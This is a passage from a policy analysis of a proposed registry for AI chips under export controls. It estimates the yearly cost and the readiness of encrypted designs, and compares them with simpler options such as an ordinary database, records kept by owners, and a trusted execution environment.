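For chips outside the chain, Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff. These need little new technology, but how well they would work is unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

Outside evidence sometimes includes the chips' own identifiers. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips through monitoring software that their operators had left open to the internet, at addresses that appeared to be in China, The Vanguard USA reported. The software disclosed a unique identifier for each chip. If a registry recorded those identifiers, a regulator could look up who last signed for each one. Lava cautioned that internet addresses do not reliably show location and that its finding did not establish an export violation. A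 match would therefore be a reason to inspect the recorded owner's site.

### Chips sold before the records began

A new registry would start with millions of chips that have no signed history. Manufacturers could supply their old sales records, which would identify the first buyer but often not the current owner. Some honest owners bought their chips second-hand and have only an invoice.

The regulator could give owners a fixed period, perhaps six months, to declare undocumented chips without penalty. Treating every such chip as contraband would encourage owners to keep quiet. But a smuggler could use the same period to register chips already in China as being in Malaysia, so the regulator should accept an undocumented chip only after it has passed a location check or an inspector has seen it.

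These entries should still carry a separate mark that inspectors see when they open a leaf, and inspectors should check them more often, because a location check or a visit can establish where a chip is when it enters the registry, but not who held it before. From then on, the owner would need a signed transfer to pass the chip to anyone else. If chips stay in service for about six years, most of those without a signed history would be out of service by the early 2030s.

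## What would it cost, and would a simpler system do?

Under rough assumptions, an encrypted registry for 10 million chips would cost between $19 million and $78 million a year. Less than 1% of that would go to computing, and most would pay for staff, mainly at the 200 chip owners. A readable database would cost about half as much and support the same queries, so the choice between them depends on how much damage a stolen list would do.

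### Is 10 million chips realistic?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates quarterly sales of AI chips from financial reports, prices and analysts' figures. Its median estimates from the start of 2022 to about October 2025 add up to 20.7 million chips. Nvidia accounts for 9.5 million of these, Google for 5.7 million and Amazon for 3.5 million, with AMD and Huawei making up the rest. The illustrative registry is about the right size for Nvidia's chips alone, but half the size needed for all five companies.

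These are sales figures, so they include some chips that have since failed or gone out of use. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia chip at three to six years, so most of them should still be running. Sales were about 10 million in the year to September 2025. At that pace, the total would have passed 30 million by December 2026.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a different number from the same database: total computing power, with one of Nvidia's B200 chips counting as about 2.5 H100s. Computing power has grown by about 3.3 times a year, while the number of chips has grown more slowly because each new model is more powerful. Nvidia sold fewer chips in the third quarter of 2025 (1.0 million) than in the last quarter of 2024 (1.2 million).

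The size of a registry also depends on which chips the law covers. Google's v5e and Amazon's Trainium1 and Inferentia make up about 3.4 million of the total, but each chip has only about a fifth of an H100's performance, so a registry could leave them out and exclude little computing power.

### A yearly budget

The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the Chip Security Act works out to about $200,000 a year for each extra employee, or $100 an hour. The budget below uses that rate for everyone except outside auditors. The server and data prices come from earlier sections, and the other inputs are guesses.

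| Item | Low assumption | High assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 7 servers with 16 cores each | 28 servers | $0.05–0.2 million |
| Data transfer | 4 terabytes | 240 terabytes | under $0.03 million |
| Custodians' staff | 2 people at each of 5 custodians | 5 people at each | $2–5 million |
| Regulator's technical staff | 8 people | 20 people | $1.6–4 million |
| Software audits | 16 weeks of an auditor's time at $15,000 | 72 weeks at $25,000 | $0.2–1.8 million |
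| Key ceremonies | 4 at $25,000 | 12 at $40,000 | $0.1–0.5 million |
| Integration by 200 owners | $70,000 each | $280,000 each | $14–56 million |
| Correcting errors | 10,000 errors, 1 hour each | 50,000 errors, 2 hours each | $1–10 million |
| Total | | | $19–78 million |

A key ceremony is a supervised meeting where the custodians create, test or renew their shares of a key. The high figure for data transfer comes mostly from traffic between the custodians in the gun registry prototype.

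The owners' costs make up nearly three-quarters of the total. In the low case, each owner spends six months of one person's time connecting its inventory system to the registry, spread over five years, and then a quarter of one person's time running it. In the high case, the connection takes two years of work and running it takes one full-time employee.

This cost would be small for large owners. At Epoch's assumed price of $25,000 for an H100, 50,000 chips cost $1.25 billion, and $280,000 is about 0.02% of that. But an owner with 500 chips would need much of the same software, and the same bill would be over 2% of the price of its chips every year. The regulator could reduce the cost by giving every owner the same program, as the Boston wage survey did with a web page. If that cut each owner's work to five weeks a year, the low estimate would fall from $19 million to about $9 million.

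Tripling the number of chips to 30 million would add $2 million to $20 million to the cost, nearly all of it for correcting errors. Faster cryptography would therefore save very little, while barcode scanners and good forms could save millions by preventing errors.

Encryption accounts for about half of the total cost. That covers the custodians, ceremonies, audits and servers, plus half of the owners' integration work, assuming they would have to do the other half for any registry. A readable database would then cost roughly $10 million to $42 million.

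Location checks and inspections would cost extra, but a readable registry would need them too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for location checks with several dozen landmark servers. The higher estimate given earlier assumes 100 to 500 servers.

### How ready are the methods?

Four levels of readiness help to compare the systems described in earlier sections.

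| Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory prototype | It works on invented data | The encrypted gun registry, the zkLedger bank ledger |
| Pilot on real data | It has answered a real question at least once | Estonia's study of students and taxes, Statistics Netherlands' private set intersection |
| Commercial service at scale | Large numbers of people depend on it | Password checks with an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF), caller identification with private information retrieval (PIR) |
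| Routine government use | Officials use it repeatedly as part of their work | Boston's wage survey comes closest |

It is hard to judge how mature two of the methods are. Solana's range proofs were commercially available, but hardly anyone was using them when researchers found the flaws. Threshold decryption has produced real election results, but for an association with only hundreds of voters.

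A complete chip registry would combine most of these methods, so it can't be more ready than the least mature of them. The gun registry, its closest precedent, is still at the first level. A system that only adds up all owners' holdings could start as a pilot almost immediately, because the Boston system has already done the same calculation with salaries.

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a similar scale: "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" and "speculative". A chip registry is near-term, meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Software location checks are also near-term, while physical inspections and trade data analysis are deployable now. Ansari does not rate private set intersection, multiparty computation or threshold decryption as parts of a registry. Ansari does rate a similar-looking mechanism, which requires several governments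 to sign before a chip cluster can train a model, as speculative. That mechanism controls what chips do rather than who can read a record. The ratings come from Ansari's own reading of the literature, not a survey of experts.

Harack, Trager and colleagues assess whole agreements between states in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study led from Oxford University. They judge that governments could not verify rules about data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They consider ordinary cryptography one of the most dependable parts, since the internet already relies on it. For a chip registry, they worry more about identifying the chips, because it is unclear how well the secret keys inside current chips would resist theft. If inspectors updated the registry only on rare visits, a cruder method might be enough, such as gluing glitter to each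 chip and photographing the pattern.

### Standards and procurement

Government buyers often depend on standards because they cannot judge the cryptography themselves. The Estonian finance ministry's IT centre had this problem when it reviewed the code for the student study.

Some of the building blocks have formal standards. NIST has standardised hash functions, digital signatures and quantum-resistant key exchange. ISO and IEC have published standards for secret sharing (ISO/IEC 19592) and for multiparty computation based on it (ISO/IEC 4922). ISO/IEC 18033-6 covers two older kinds of homomorphic encryption, but not the lattice-based kind that the caller-identification service uses. The Internet Research Task Force published a specification for OPRFs in 2023. NIST is still collecting designs for threshold decryption.

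Certifying a product is a separate step from standardising the method it uses. NIST and its Canadian counterpart run a certification programme in which accredited laboratories test cryptographic modules against a standard called FIPS 140-3. American federal agencies generally have to use tested modules to protect sensitive data. The programme validates only algorithms that NIST has approved, so a certificate could cover the device that stores an OPRF key but not the OPRF calculation itself. A regulator buying range proofs or PIR would probably have to commission its own reviews, which is why the high estimate for audits is $1.8 million.

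The public bodies described earlier bought cautiously. Estonia's tax board could compare an encrypted and an ordinary system from one supplier, and chose the ordinary one for reasons other than price. Massachusetts hired Boston University only after its simpler system had been in use for years. A chip regulator might do best to start with one small service and add others once its staff understand the first.

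### Three simpler systems

The first alternative is an ordinary database with strict controls. Each official can see only what their job requires, two people must approve any large export, and a separate inspectorate keeps the access log. If the software limited each official to 200 lookups a day, one dishonest official would need 137 years to copy 10 million entries.

In the second, owners keep their own records and the regulator asks for them when needed. The November export rule works roughly this way, since exporters must keep evidence about their foreign customers. A monthly commitment from each owner would let the regulator detect any later changes to the records, and at 32 bytes per owner, the regulator would store only 6.4 kilobytes a month.

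The third puts the database in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor.

| | Database with strict controls | Records kept by owners | Database in a TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking one serial number | Immediate | The regulator asks up to 200 owners, which alerts them | Immediate, and the operator need not see the number |
| Testing a total against a limit | Immediate | The owner reports its total and an auditor checks it | Immediate, with only a yes or no as output |
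| Reconciling several parties' records | Immediate once everyone has reported | The regulator first collects the lists it wants to compare | Immediate, with only the mismatches as output |
| Opening a record under legal authority | The regulator looks it up | The owner produces it, or claims to have lost it | The program releases it after checking a signed court order |
| What one successful break-in exposes | All 10 million entries | One owner's entries, 50,000 on average | All 10 million entries, if the attacker defeats the processor's protection |

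The first and third systems answer all four queries faster than the encrypted registry would. Records kept by owners are the hardest to steal all at once, but they are a poor way to trace a stray chip.

### How a trusted execution environment would work

The processor encrypts data before writing it to memory and decrypts it only when a calculation needs it, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains. An operator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

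1. The processor loads the registry program into the protected area, hashes it, and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in.
2. Each owner checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program it has already inspected.
3. The owner encrypts its records so that only the program inside the protected area can decrypt them.
4. The program answers the four permitted queries and releases nothing else. It encrypts everything it saves to disk.

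Ansari rates the use of TEEs to prove what an AI developer has been computing as "requires R&D", partly because the protection on Nvidia's H100 did not extend across many chips. A registry would avoid this problem because its two gigabytes would fit in the protected memory of a single ordinary server, without any AI chips.

The owners would have to trust the program, the manufacturer and whoever guards the building. A programming error could reveal too much information, just as a missing equation can undermine a zero-knowledge proof. The operator could also hide a recent transfer by restoring an older encrypted copy of the database, unless the owners compared the database's current state with a published commitment.

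The manufacturer is harder to check. It designs the processor and certifies the keys inside, so someone with access to its signing keys could make a fake machine look genuine. Harack and colleagues note that no known method can examine the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying the chip. Even if a government took apart a dozen processors, it could not be sure the next one was identical. The United States and China would therefore have to take each other's processors on trust. Inspectors can reliably image much older and simpler chips. These would be too slow for AI, but they might be fast enough for a small registry if the two governments were willing to design a machine together.

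There are other ways to attack a TEE. Ansari lists several attacks on Intel's SGX, an early commercial TEE, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. An attacker can also learn about protected data by measuring how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses. In 2025, several research teams published attacks that recovered secrets from Intel's and AMD's protected environments by attaching inexpensive equipment to a server's memory. Manufacturers generally do not claim to protect against sophisticated physical attacks like these. If researchers break the cryptography built into the processor, the regulator may have to replace the hardware.

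Ansari argues that protection for AI chips does not have to be perfect, because even a government could not afford to open thousands of chips one by one, and inspectors can find tampering later if it leaves visible traces. Neither reason applies to a registry in a TEE. A spy would have to defeat only one machine to get all 10 million entries, and discovering the theft afterwards would not make the list secret again.

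Harack and colleagues suggest a stronger arrangement for sensitive computing between rivals, in which both sides inspect the hardware of a data centre in neutral territory and then monitor it with cameras and other sensors. They add that a regulator could build a similar centre at home and let industry and civil-society groups check it. Such a centre would make physical attacks much harder to hide, but would add considerably to the cost.

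### The case for a readable list

Investigators rarely know all their questions in advance, because each question often depends on the previous answer. Suppose an analyst suspects a distributor in Malaysia. They might first ask which other buyers share its address, then which of those received chips within a week of its shipments, and then who bought chips from them. This could take an afternoon with a readable database, but an encrypted one could need new software, an audit and the custodians' consent for each new kind of question. If each audit took four weeks, as zkSecurity's review of Solana did, the audits for these three questions would take twelve weeks.

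Analyzing trade data also depends on being able to search for unexpected patterns. A regulator limited to the four queries would miss schemes that the queries' designers did not foresee.

Prosecutors also need readable evidence, because a judge or jury has to see which chips the defendant held and when, and the defence must be able to challenge the records. A zero-knowledge proof is of little use here. An owner's failure to prove that it is within its limit may justify a search, but it does not show how many chips the owner had or even that it broke the rules.

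Threshold decryption can supply readable records, and the owners' commitments can show that nobody has altered them. American federal courts are already familiar with this kind of evidence. Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a qualified person certify that a digital copy is authentic, typically by comparing hashes. In practice, though, the custodians' keys must still work when a case reaches appeal years later. Defendants may also demand other owners' records, for instance to show that the registry often contains errors, and each request would open more entries.

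Supporters of a simpler system can also argue that governments already keep sensitive information, such as tax records, in ordinary databases. A chip registry would list only 200 owners, many of whose data centres are public knowledge, so it may not need much stronger protection than tax records do.

### What a readable list leaves exposed

Other government databases have not always been secure. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. A chip registry would be smaller and easier to copy.

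An intruder who controls an ordinary database's server, or the administrator who maintains it, can bypass the limit of 200 lookups a day and copy the whole list at once. A good log might show what happened, but only afterwards. A TEE removes the administrator's access, but the processor's manufacturer, or anyone who can break into that one machine, could still get the complete inventory. With threshold encryption, a thief who stole the database would also have to compromise three of the five custodians to read it.

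This protection weakens if investigators need records so often that court-approved decryptions gradually give them their own copy of the registry. The regulator would then pay for the custodians and still have a readable list that could leak. Rules for deleting decrypted records after a case would therefore matter as much as the encryption.

The regulator could also make the list less valuable to steal by recording less. Harack and colleagues point out that exact locations are most sensitive for military chips and much less so for civilian ones. They suggest that a state could publicly accept responsibility for a chip without revealing where it is, and answer for it if challenged. A readable registry could similarly record only the country and the responsible company, leaving the street address with the owner until an inspection. This would cost almost nothing and would stop anyone who stole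 the list from using it to locate targets, but the list would still reveal how many chips each company has.
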